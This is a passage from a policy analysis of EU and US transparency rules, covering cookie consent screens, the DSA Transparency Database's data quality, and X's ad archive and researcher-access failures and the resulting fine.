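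In May 2026, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) tested 3,000 sites from the UK, reached 2,061 of them and found consent screens on 1,058. A third of these screens offered no direct refusal, and a further 17% offered one but made it less prominent. Roughly two thirds therefore had a direct refusal, against 12.6% in the 2019 survey. The older survey covered only five vendors' screens on sites popular in the UK, but the difference in samples is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Because colour has little effect on people's choices, the 17% matter much less than the third with no refusal button.

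Clarke and Mehrnezhad also tested the screens with software that reads pages aloud to blind users. It could read 95% of them, but it announced only 39% as soon as the page loaded, and only 42% had descriptive button labels. The screens that failed the legal tests also tended to be the least accessible. Making two buttons the same size does not help somebody who hears both announced only as "button", so a usability requirement should be tested with the software that disabled users rely on.

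### What a few points are worth

Suppose a site gets ten million visits a year from people who see the consent screen, and earns €10 per thousand visits with consent and €4 per thousand without. These prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. Raising the consent rate by one percentage point would then add 100,000 visits with consent and €600 a year in revenue.

If moving the refusal button to a second page raises consent by 13 points, as DITP found, the site earns an extra €7,800 a year. At the 9.4 points that Farronato and colleagues measured in ordinary browsing, it earns an extra €5,640. These sums are modest, but the change is a setting in the consent software and costs almost nothing. A site with a hundred times the traffic would gain between €564,000 and €780,000 a year. DITP's result implies that a brighter "accept" button would earn nothing extra.

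Suppose the regulator makes the site restore the button, and 17% of visitors refuse. If the site tracks them anyway, it gains 17 points, or €10,200, which is more than it made by hiding the button. The equal-ease rule thus removes the income from hiding the button but makes ignoring refusals, which is less visible, more attractive.

Publishers and advertisers object that this income pays for pages that people read free of charge. Some evidence supports them. With a neutral screen, 61% of the Americans in Farronato and colleagues' experiment accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing, so tricks alone don't explain acceptance. Participants also spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral screen. They visited 54 different sites a week, so the screens would take up about $4 of a person's time weekly at the average US wage. Among policies that keep a separate screen on each site, Farronato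 and colleagues calculate that people do best when every option is in plain view and closing the screen counts as acceptance, since most would accept anyway. That default would be unlawful in the EU, and the calculation leaves out any harm that one person's data does to others.

Under the "pay or consent" model, visitors either accept tracking or pay for access. IAB Europe, the advertising technology lobby, cites a survey in which 60% of consumers called this reasonable when they understood the bargain. A question that explains the industry's argument first will tend to get that answer. The EDPB said in 2024 that in most cases large platforms could not obtain valid consent this way. Du Marais says news publishers have nonetheless moved towards the model. It suits a firm that must make refusal easy but may charge for it.

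Du Marais disputes the fear of ruin, saying of French advertising that "we didn't kill the market". A regulator has an interest in saying so, but one firm's hearing offers some support. The retailer Fnac told CNIL's sanctions panel that its app had recommended products without asking permission partly to spare users consent fatigue, according to the campaign group PURR's *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026). The panel remarked that turnover had risen since Fnac dropped the tool in late 2024. Turnover has many causes, so this proves little, though Fnac would surely have mentioned a fall. CNIL fined the group €7 million in October 2026, according to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*.

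### Refusals that nobody honours

Clarke and Mehrnezhad loaded each site afresh three times, once making no choice, once accepting and once refusing, and recorded a minute of traffic each time. The average site sent 43.4 requests to trackers before any choice, 218.5 after acceptance and 44.5 after refusal. Refusing therefore avoids most of the tracking, but it doesn't stop the trackers that were running before the screen appeared. On 62% of the sites, trackers received more requests after refusal than before any choice. Some of this traffic may be lawful, because the UK has exempted certain analytics cookies from consent since February 2026.

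A study of 97,000 EU websites by Bouhoula and colleagues, which Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite, used a stricter measure. It found that 65.4% of sites with an option to refuse cookies still placed advertising or analytics cookies after an explicit refusal. Together with the newer figures, this suggests that a working refusal button guarantees much less than it appears to.

Waiting for the visitor's answer before setting tracking cookies is not technically hard. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that clicking accept triggered a new batch of tracking cookies, so these sites were already holding some trackers back until then and could have held back the rest.

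The cause often lies in how online advertising works. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes how a site contacts advertising companies in the usual way whatever the visitor chose, attaches a flag if the visitor refused, and trusts each recipient to discard the data. The site can truthfully say that it recorded the refusal and passed it on. An outside tester can see that the data was sent but not whether the recipients discarded it. A drafter can remove this difficulty by prohibiting the site from contacting those companies after a refusal, since any tester with a browser can see whether it does.

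In one such case, CNIL fined the publisher of the French *Vanity Fair* site €750,000. According to CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent*, the site set cookies before visitors had chosen anything, labelled some of them "strictly necessary" without explaining why, and had a "refuse all" button that did not work. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* adds that some of the 143 compliance orders of 2025 went to websites that ignored a withdrawal of consent. The 2022 fines on Google and Facebook concerned the number of clicks, which any visitor could count. Regulators choose their cases, so this doesn't prove that firms moved from the visible trick to the hidden one, but the worked example shows that they have a reason to.

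### Easy to refuse, still hard to understand

An equal refuse button lets visitors refuse, but they may still not understand the question. In DITP's survey, 31% of participants said they were uncomfortable sharing their data under any circumstances, yet only about 17% refused on the neutral screen. Fewer than half knew that companies may sell the data on. An earlier study that Bielova and colleagues cite found that 48% of users expected the website to break if they refused.

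More text is a poor remedy. The 2019 screens that listed recipients named a median of 315, and their descriptions averaged nearly 8,000 words per site, about 32 minutes of reading. A warning works better, but it also steers people. Participants who saw DITP's tracking warning were more satisfied with their choice but less inclined to think that the designer had their interests in mind. So the objection is right, but it is no reason to drop the equal button. Legislators can at least settle what happens when a visitor does nothing. In Farronato and colleagues' study, 52.2% of participants believed that closing the screen meant refusing, while most American sites treat it as acceptance.

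### California and the browser signal

In California, by contrast, a firm may sell or share personal data for advertising until the person objects, and the law covers only firms above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, according to *One String to Rule Them All* (2026). The state's regulations require "symmetry in choice", meaning that the more private option may not take longer or be harder to reach than the less private one. The binding text includes examples, such as a banner that offers only "accept all" and "more information", which is not symmetrical. French sites could not be certain that such a banner was unacceptable until CNIL issued its decisions.

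In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500 for several breaches, one of them a cookie tool that took two steps to opt out and one to opt back in. Two months later it fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 after the shop's opt-out tool had failed for 40 days. The agency held the company responsible even though it had relied on a vendor's software. Both fines were far smaller than the French ones, but the Honda case shows that a regulator can penalize a company for adding one extra step to opting out.

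Californians can also opt out on every site at once with Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that attaches a short signal to each request. Sites covered by the law must treat the signal as an opt-out. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, reached every major browser but failed because no law required sites to obey it, according to the survey *SoK* (2025). GPC gained legal force in California with a 2022 settlement against the cosmetics chain Sephora. By November 2025, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey also required sites to respect it, according to *Technical Report* (2025), which lists *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* among the organisations that helped develop GPC.

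Sites honour the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal unevenly. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) examined the websites of about 2,070 US banks and found that 64 respected the signal, while 70.1% allowed third-party cookies. Banks can be expected to score low, since many are small and California exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites a measurement in which turning on the signal led sites to send 30% fewer tracking cookies, on average, before the user made any choice. Compliance is improving slowly, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). From 2027 California will require every browser to include the setting, so people will no longer have to look for a browser or extension that has it.

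The welfare case for letting users set cookie preferences once, in their browser, is strong. Farronato and colleagues estimate that this is worth $3.70 more per user per week than the best possible site-by-site screen, mostly because it saves time. About 62% of their participants preferred it, and the same share of DITP's participants said they would use a browser extension that worked this way.

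### The Digital Omnibus and cookies

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have moved cookie consent into the GDPR and required websites to honour machine-readable signals from browsers. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU governments deleted both provisions in their October position. The Council had moved to delete the signal requirement after intensive lobbying, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"; Dachwitz, 2026). Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that nineteen digital rights groups have asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's version.

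The governments' text instead lists six purposes that need no consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring ads chosen only by the page's content. That would remove some screens. The text also leaves cookies in the ePrivacy Directive, which should preserve CNIL's power to act alone. The Commission's plan would in many cases have handed that power to Ireland. None of this is law yet, and members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

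The governments also want a site to wait four months after a refusal before it asks again, where the Commission had proposed six. Suppose a visitor refuses nine times out of ten and returns every week to a site that saves only acceptances. If each answer is independent of the last, the chance that this visitor accepts at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵², or more than 99%. With a four-month wait, the site can ask three times in the year and the chance falls to 27%. With a six-month wait, it falls to 19%. Even a visitor who never tires of refusing can accept by an occasional slip, and the site stops asking after one acceptance.

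## Public databases of moderation decisions

Hardly anyone would notice a bad entry in a database of moderation decisions, whereas people look for the refusal button on a cookie screen and notice when it is missing. By the European Commission's count in September 2026, 367 platforms had sent its Transparency Database 3.8 billion statements of reasons in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Faults come to light only when somebody analyses the data in bulk, as several research teams have done since the database opened in September 2023.

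### How a decision becomes a public record

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it harder to find, suspends an account or stops paying the account's owner. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also send the statement to the Transparency Database "without undue delay", after removing personal data. The database doesn't include the post, so outsiders can study how a platform describes its decisions but can't check whether any of them was right.

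Under European Commission guidance, a platform registers and the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator for the DSA) gives it access to a test environment. Once its trial submissions work, the platform moves to the live system, where it can type records into a web form or send them through an API in batches of up to 100. From the next day, anyone can search the records or download them in daily files. The records drop out of the search after 180 days, and the Commission moves the daily files to an internal archive after 18 months. Anyone planning a comparison over several years, like the one that exposed the gaps in Amazon's data exports, has to download the files before then.

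A platform must always state whether the content was illegal or merely against its terms, choose a category of infringement and a content type, and declare whether software found the content and whether it made the decision. Other fields are compulsory only when they apply, such as the rule in the platform's terms that the user broke. The rest, including the content's language and keywords, are optional. Platforms choose most answers from fixed lists, but a few free-text fields let them describe the facts in their own words.

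### Valid records with little in them

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. All eight met the formal requirements, mostly by giving the least informative answers available.

| Field | Status | What the eight platforms entered |
|---|---|---|
| Category of infringement | Required, one of 14 | "Scope of platform service" most often at five platforms |
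| Content type | Required, one or more of eight | "Other" for everything on Pinterest and LinkedIn |
| Restriction | At least one of four kinds | Never more than one kind, and never a monetary one |
| Further categories | Optional | Used by Pinterest and X only, in under 0.04% of records |
| Keywords | Optional, from a list of 55 | Used by four platforms; YouTube's were all "other" |
| Language of the content | Optional | Left blank by all eight |

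"Scope of platform service" is a catch-all category that covers age limits, regional and language restrictions, forbidden goods, and nudity. A platform that removes a sexual image can therefore file it there or under pornography, so two platforms' figures may differ only because they file the same kind of content differently. YouTube explained its keywords by saying it had not finished matching its own labels to the list, which is believable for a system that was only weeks old.

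That excuse weakens with time. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's first 100 days with the last 100 days up to the end of October 2024. The average share of records in the catch-all category fell from 42.7% to 41.0%. YouTube and Snapchat used the category substantially less, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. The Commission later revised the categories, but the most common one on its September 2026 list, which covers all platforms and not only social media, was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

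Vague labels limited what Shahi and colleagues could learn from the data. They used 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 to test whether the eight platforms had moderated differently around that June's European Parliament election. They found no general shift, but they did find sudden spikes. On 10 May TikTok suspended a large number of accounts for being outside the scope of its service, and on 21 July YouTube blocked a large number of ads for "other restricted businesses", a group that can include sellers of official documents. The researchers could not tell whether either spike was related to the election. They could explain a September spike at LinkedIn because the company had filed the comments under "negative effects on civic discourse or elections", a more precise label that was available to every platform. LinkedIn had acted about 45 days after users posted the comments,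 which dates them to mid-July, around the time the new Parliament voted on the Commission's president.

Optional fields fared worse than the catch-all. In those eight months TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn filled in none of them, and the other four platforms used a few in a small minority of records. The first study presumes that platforms skip the language field because it is optional. They have the information, since they sell advertising by language. Another optional field lets a platform mark content that broke both its own terms and the law, and only Snapchat uses it systematically. In the second half of 2025 Snapchat marked 28.9% of its removals under its terms this way. Its young users may run into unusual kinds of illegal content, so the percentage can't be applied to other platforms, but theirs is unlikely to be zero.

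### Late, missing and impossible records

Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million records that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. They first measured how long each platform took to file a record after making a moderation decision.

LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube usually filed a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it sent nothing on 36 days. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, then worked through the backlog with a median delay of 30.9 days. X and TikTok had both been faster in 2023, when X filed mostly on the day of the decision and TikTok's average delay peaked at eight days. Pinterest also stopped filing for 16 days in October but caught up within a week, which is consistent with a technical failure.

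Volume can't explain X's delay. X filed about 220,000 records in the half-year, while YouTube filed more than 230 times as many with a delay of a day. However, the phrase "without undue delay" gives X some leeway because it doesn't specify a number of days, so a regulator has to argue that 31 days is undue. A fixed limit, like the GDPR's one month for access requests, would make that argument unnecessary. Three of the eight platforms already file within about a day, so a drafter could set a limit of one week and still leave a margin for breakdowns.

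X's records are also hard to believe. In its first 100 days in the database, X reported that it had made every decision without software and on the day the user posted the content. It also reported that 99.8% of the records concerned synthetic media, meaning content made or altered with AI. Staff would have needed to spot deepfakes by eye, at scale, within hours. But in its own transparency report for an overlapping period, X attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts to software. A year later, Shahi and colleagues found that X still reported purely manual review in 99% of its records, and the pattern was unchanged in late 2025.

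The defect persisted after notice, which is the sign that section 1 gave the most weight. X did not change what it filed even after researchers had published the contradiction and the Commission had opened proceedings against it in December 2023, partly over its transparency. X's motive remains unknown, but by 2025 a simple oversight was no longer a credible explanation.

Meta's mismatch is easier to excuse. Facebook and Instagram describe heavy use of automatic removal in their reports but have not classified any database record as fully automated. The Commission's documentation defined "fully automated" as a decision process with no human intervention, but did not specify where that process begins. Meta has people who check the accuracy of its software, and it may have counted their work as human intervention. Trujillo and colleagues reject this reading in a 2025 study and propose a narrower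 test, under which a decision is fully automated if no person flagged or reviewed the particular item. The Commission could have resolved the ambiguity at any time by adopting that definition.

Shahi and colleagues found 12,010 TikTok records that dated the moderation before the content's publication, and records with the same error from Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn. These errors were rare, about 0.1% of what TikTok filed on the worst day, and no firm gains anything from them. But they show how little the Commission checks incoming records, since it accepted thousands that a computer could have rejected by comparing two dates.

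### Cross-checking the database against the reports

Platforms must describe the same decisions twice, once record by record in the database and once as totals in their transparency reports. The two should agree, so each can be used to check the other. In 2023 researchers had to copy the totals by hand from reports with different layouts and definitions, and they could not compare every platform on every point. From 1 July 2025 the Commission required standard templates with common categories and machine-readable files. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025, so Trujillo and colleagues could run the comparison with software.

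YouTube shows the largest discrepancy. Its report lists 29.95 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database holds 0.17 million. The first figure is about 176 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 176 is 5.17. The published value is 5.186 because the researchers used unrounded counts. They call it "log-odds", though it is the logarithm of a plain ratio.

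The logarithm of the ratio is 0 when the two counts match, positive when the report has more actions, and negative when the database has more. It is +0.69 if the report has twice as many actions as the database and −0.69 if it has half as many, so errors of equal proportion get equal weight in either direction.

| Own-initiative actions under the platform's terms | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Log-ratio |
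|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.015 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.052 |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.068 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.089 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.425 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.299 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.357 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.186 |
| X | none | 20.87 | cannot be calculated |

Four of the nine series agree to within 0.09, or roughly 9%. An assessor can use that as a rough guide to the noise to expect from a firm that tries to comply, and has reason to question any gap much above 0.1.

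Log-ratios can mislead in several ways. Combining YouTube's two rows would give 49.15 million actions in the database and 78.20 million in the report, for a log-ratio of 0.46. That is close to TikTok's 0.425 and would hide the fact that almost all of YouTube's records for user content were missing. The logarithm also hides absolute size. TikTok's ratio represents nearly 90 million actions without a record, three times YouTube's shortfall. X has no ratio because calculating one would require dividing by zero, so an automatic ranking would omit the worst case unless it were designed to handle this.

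Similar totals don't guarantee that the other fields agree either. The counts of YouTube's actions on ads in its report and in the database differ by 1.5%, but the share attributed to software is far larger in the report.

A cross-check also can't show which of two figures is wrong, or whether both are correct but count different things. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly bulk spam, from the duty to give reasons, while a platform may well count spam in its report. Of the 37.0 million removals in Instagram's second DSA report, 29.6 million were spam. Trujillo and colleagues compared totals without taking spam out, so part of YouTube's shortfall may be lawful. The exemption doesn't explain why X has filed no records for breaches of its terms when its 2023 report listed tens of thousands of removals for violent speech and abuse. A drafter who wants to check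 one disclosure against another should make both cover the same decisions, or have firms report the exempt ones on a separate line.

The counts of actions that followed outside notices are just as erratic, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions after notices of illegal content but filed 1.76 million records of such actions in the database. A firm trying to hide something would be unlikely to make that mistake, and Snapchat had a history of confusing terms. In 2023 it labelled hundreds of records as coming from "trusted flaggers", the expert bodies that regulators appoint under the DSA, before any existed, and it had an internal programme of the same name.

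Trujillo and colleagues then scored each platform from 1 to 5 on the timeliness, consistency and completeness of its database submissions, and on the formatting, consistency and completeness of its reports. Completeness counted three times as much as formatting, since an analyst can repair a badly formatted file but can't recover missing data. X scored 1.00 for the database, the lowest possible. Its reports scored 5, 4 and 5, a weighted average of 4.67, which tied with Facebook and Instagram for the best result. The researchers acknowledge that the weights and scores involve judgement, but no plausible weighting would close the gap between X's two averages.

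They suspect that separate teams at X handle the twice-yearly report and the live feed. X does the report well, so it can count its own decisions, but it may still have neglected the feed. The report needs a few competent people for a few weeks, while the feed needs engineers to keep it running all year, and X shed much of its staff after its 2022 takeover.

### Checks within one firm's filings

In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) divide cross-checks into internal checks within a single report, external checks between different disclosures, and historical checks between reports from different periods. They apply all three to Instagram's first four reports, which predate the templates.

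In the first report, the categories listed in the table of removals did not cover 71.4 million of the 76.3 million removals. Instagram labelled the total as "including other violations", so the gap is better described as another catch-all than as an inconsistency, which is how Sekwenz and colleagues count it. Spam, which became a separate category only in the second report, probably made up most of the remainder.

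An external check found 17.99 million account terminations in Instagram's third report and 12.56 million in the database, 30% fewer. For the fourth report, the database had 28% more than the report. This change in direction suggests poor record-keeping more than deliberate misreporting. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram wrote in its 2024 risk assessment that it generates some database records afterwards from system logs, separately from the moderation process, and its auditors noted the same difficulty.

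Comparing Instagram's reports over time mostly raised questions. Total removals fell from 76.3 million to 12.1 million over three reports, and Instagram gave no reason. Removals for child nudity and physical abuse rose almost sixfold between the second and third reports, while automated removals in that category fell by a quarter. Either change could reflect a new policy, a new definition or a real event. Readers would not have had to guess if the rules had required a sentence explaining any large change.

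### How steering changes the statistics

A cross-check compares what a firm entered in two places, so it can't detect an error that arises before the firm enters anything. The design of reporting forms causes one such error.

Under the DSA, users can report a post as a breach of the platform's terms or file an Article 16 notice that it is illegal. Platforms record the resulting decisions on different grounds. Suppose 1,000 people each report a different illegal post, 900 of them choose the terms-of-service route because it is shorter, and the platform removes every post. If it records each removal according to the route the user chose, its statistics will show 900 breaches of its terms and 100 illegal posts. Each record will be formally defensible, and the totals in the database will match those in the platform's transparency report, but both will undercount illegal posts by 90%.

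The same problem had already arisen in Germany. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, the national forerunner of the DSA's reporting duties, also relied on reports of legal complaints. Sekwenz and colleagues recount that platforms' separate routes for flagging legal and contractual violations skewed the figures. The authorities penalised Facebook over its reporting.

A platform can lose its exemption from liability if it ignores a legal notice, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*, so its incentive to steer users away from such notices goes beyond appearances. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had put unnecessary steps and dark patterns in the way of people reporting illegal content. HateAid's count of 5 clicks for one route and at least 15 for the other, cited earlier, is consistent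 with that finding.

Meta settled this part of the case on 30 November 2026, and the Commission made its promises legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists them. Users will reach the notice form within two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20. Meta will fill in the web address and logged-in users' names, offer common categories such as fraud instead of demanding a legal explanation, and separate legal notices from complaints about its terms. It will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer first. People appealing a decision, who until now could not explain why, will get a text box and may attach three files.

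Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta avoided a fine on these points. In The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said these were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the DSA, and that platforms had not offered enough in other open cases.

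The two-click rule is easy to check, but it covers only the steps to reach the form. An assessor should also count the steps to complete a notice and compare them with the terms-of-service route. If the legal route is still longer, many users will keep avoiding it. Following CNIL's principle, reporting a post as illegal should take no more effort than reporting it as a breach of the platform's rules.

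The change will also make the statistics harder to compare over time. If the new form works, notices of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram should jump from spring 2027, and the reports for the first half of that year will combine notices from the old and new forms. Some readers will almost certainly mistake the jump for a surge in illegal content. A rule on reporting templates could require firms to state when they changed a form used to collect the reported data.

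### What the fixed formats achieved

The templates made errors much easier to find. Trujillo and colleagues found that X had listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, and that TikTok had used country codes for seven of the EU's 24 official languages. YouTube entered a link to a PDF where the template asked for its user numbers. Those numbers included 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, 65% more than a generous upper limit the researchers calculated from the country's residents, businesses and foreign tourists. Google attributed the excess to the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, though it had counted signed-in users.

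The templates also made firms publish figures they would not have chosen to show. Before the templates, Instagram reported how often it overturned automated decisions (8.4%) and TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6%, so nobody could compare the two. The templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall, which is the share of offending items that the software catches. If 50 posts in 10,000 break the rules, software that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate and has a recall of zero. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that its software misses nearly all offending items. More likely, YouTube calculated recall in some unusual way, but readers who saw only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to question it.

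The templates did not stop platforms from filing the errors. All eight still had faults, many of which, such as missing languages and wrong codes, a program could have rejected before publication. Trujillo and colleagues recommend this kind of validation. It would not have caught YouTube's missing records, since both of its files could be correctly formatted. But the Commission holds the database and receives the reports, so it could calculate the log-ratio itself every six months and demand an explanation for every gap above a set size.

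Some specialists think templates do harm because firms fill in the boxes and stop there, a concern also raised at the DSA workshop in section 1. X offers some support for this view. Its 2023 report, written before there was any template, was among the most detailed of the eight, while its entries in the rigid database were nearly worthless. But X's report stayed good after the templates arrived, so the format can't have caused the difference. Free-format reports also had problems, such as Instagram's catch-all total. The critics do have a point about cases the template did not foresee. It required software accuracy by language, but Snapchat gave figures by country, explaining that it does not generally track the language of content. YouTube broke the format by reporting advertising separately, which happened to expose its missing records. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that a template should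 permit such departures under stated conditions, and a drafter could require a note with each one.

Platforms can fairly put part of the blame on the database. The public consultation on its design was held in mid-2023, leaving the largest firms only a few months to build their systems. The form had no option for decisions aimed at an account, so Facebook and Instagram entered more than half of their first records as "other" and typed "account" beside it. In late 2025 the share was over 75%. These entries were honest, and measuring malicious compliance by the use of "other" would wrongly put Meta near the top. Listing synthetic media as a content type was another mistake, because an AI-generated video is also a video. Researchers have proposed a separate yes-or-no field instead.

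Reporting is a real burden for small platforms, which joined the database in February 2024, but that burden is a weak defence for the eight very large ones. LinkedIn and Snapchat submit their records on the same day, and Google submitted almost 49 million records for YouTube's ads in the half-year when it submitted 0.17 million for user content. Design faults explain many of the vague entries and some of the disagreement over automation. They don't explain the 56 days on which X submitted almost nothing, because a platform can send its records on time without a better list of categories.

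## Advertising archives and researcher access

The European Commission runs the Transparency Database, which holds whatever platforms file. Platforms run their own advertising archives and systems for researcher access, so they control which searches work, how long they take and who may make them. X received the first fine under the DSA partly for how it used that control.

### What Articles 39 and 40 require

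Article 39 of the DSA requires the archive to record each ad's content and subject, the advertiser, whoever paid, the dates it ran, the groups targeted or excluded, and how many people it reached. Users must be able to run "multicriteria queries", which combine several conditions, such as all ads for a type of medicine shown in Spain in March. The same information must be available through an API.

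Article 40(12) gives researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. They need this access because copying hundreds of thousands of public posts by hand is impractical.

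These duties now extend to ChatGPT. According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the Commission recently designated it as a very large search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. X's duties took effect four months after the Commission notified it of its designation.

### How X's archive failed

The European Commission found other faults in X's ad archive besides the 200-second wait described earlier. Each search required one EU country, one advertiser picked from a list, and a time period. Users could not search by an ad's content, payer or targeting, or search the whole EU at once, so they had to know the advertiser before they could find the ad. AI Forensics, a research group, used Meta's archive to uncover ads, probably Russian in origin, that spread disinformation before the 2024 European elections. An expert from CheckFirst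 told the Commission that nobody could do equivalent research on X without better search functions.

The narrow search made the delay much worse. A researcher who wants the ads of 165 advertisers in all 27 EU countries for one period needs 165 × 27 = 4,455 searches. Run one after another, these take more than ten days at 200 seconds each, or under 19 hours at the 15 seconds the Commission achieved. A search covering the whole EU would cut the number of searches to 165.

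X told users that a report could take a while "depending on your search and filter selections". When the Commission asked about the delay, X replied that each report "should take 3.334 minutes to process" by design, whatever the number of ads, the country or the period. That answer is strong evidence that somebody at X knew about the delay, but it doesn't show why anyone chose it.

In their 2024 comparison of ad archives, the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst checked the accuracy of X's archive by looking up ten ads that one user had seen the day before. A researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris ran a much harder test, drawing 250 ads at random from 31,362 shown to 151 French users over more than seven months. X's archive contained 58% of the 250.

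X objected that the sample was small and only French. For a simple random sample of 250, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 42 points. The margin should be somewhat wider because several ads came from the same advertiser, but a second sample of 11,045 ads from large advertisers gave a similar result, with 52.2% appearing in the archive. That figure excludes one advertiser whose ads were all missing, and including them lowers it to about 47%. The French sample can't establish the rate in other countries, but X offered no competing measurement.

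The Paris study attributed most of the gaps to suspended or deleted accounts. Ads from those accounts are probably among the ones a fraud investigator most wants to see. Records also vanished over time, which a test on the day after an ad appears can't detect. On 7 May 2024, a report on one games advertiser in Germany listed more than 260 ads. On 13 June, a report for the same advertiser and period was empty, although some of those ads were less than a year old.

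When X did list an ad, it linked to the post instead of providing the content. The advertiser could delete or alter the post, and X's terms forbade automated copying. X supplied posts that users had declared promotional in a separate 13-gigabyte file with at least 161 million entries, each of which appeared to occur at least 57 times. Without the repeats, the file would have been about 230 megabytes, small enough for ordinary data software to open.

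The API used the same search system as the web page, with the same limits, and returned an error message. The message directed users to paid subscriptions, but the Commission got the same error with a $100-a-month subscription.

X argued, correctly, that a downloadable file lets researchers filter and combine data. But the Commission read Article 39 as requiring results that people can also view on the site. A study that X itself cited recommended an API for bulk work and a searchable web page for everyone else. A drafter should ask for both, because a journalist checking one ad and a researcher analysing a million have different needs.

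### How X handled researchers

Thousands of academics used Twitter's free research API until early 2023, when the company, now called X, closed the programme and offered paid subscriptions instead. A survey documented more than a hundred research projects that stopped or were cancelled between April and November 2023.

Article 40 applied to X from 28 August 2023, but X had no application form until 9 November. X told the Commission that researchers could have written to an email address in the meantime, but it had never announced this. The alternative was a subscription that cost $5,000 a month.

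By the end of that year, researchers had submitted 143 applications through the new form. X approved none until 26 January 2024. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7% and that X mentioned only three part-time employees working on applications.

| | Twitter's academic programme | X under Article 40, to May 2024 |
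|---|---|---|
| Researchers with access | Thousands | 12 |
| Posts per month, by default | 10 million | 1 million |
| Duration | Indefinite or tailored | About six months |

Each stage added delay or uncertainty. The form asked about board members, shareholders and "indirect" funding, which Article 40 does not mention. Two researchers feared that X was using the form to map who funds the research field, and X had recently sued several researchers who had criticised it. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. Its standard rejection email had no space for specific reasons and came from an unmonitored address. Applicants learned their quota only after approval. One asked for data until September 2026 but received access only until 30 June 2024, so he was still negotiating for a larger quota when his access was about to end.

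X also rejected applicants based outside the EU, and those whose projects did not concern EU risks "directly and exclusively". The Commission held that Article 40(12) sets conditions on the research, not on the researcher's location or employer. A study of election interference worldwide can qualify if the comparison helps explain interference in the EU. Marsh and Seiling welcome that reading but note that researchers must still use the data "solely" for research on EU risks, and that it is unclear how far this restricts what they publish.

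Platforms have a legitimate reason to vet applicants, because posts in bulk are personal data and a careless recipient could expose the people who wrote them. X argued that it had to balance access against privacy and other interests without any guidance from the Commission. The Commission accepted X's position on the length of access but found infringements on the other points. Privacy concerns can justify questions about data security, but they can't explain why X sent its approvals in batches on two dates, 26 January and 22 April 2024.

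The Commission also held that a platform may not use its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages with a program). Researchers do not need to ask permission first, because waiting for it could cause undue delay. This right reduces their legal risk more than their risk of being blocked, because in practice a platform can still detect and block the program, and the researcher must then prove eligibility to have the block lifted.

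### The fine and what followed

The Commission fined X €40 million for the researcher access failures and €35 million for the archive, according to Particle.news' *EU Fines X €120 Million Under Digital Services Act Over Transparency Breaches*. The remaining €45 million was for X's paid "verified" badge. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. X had argued that the law was too new to justify any fine. The Commission replied that accepting this argument would delay a law that legislators wanted to apply quickly.

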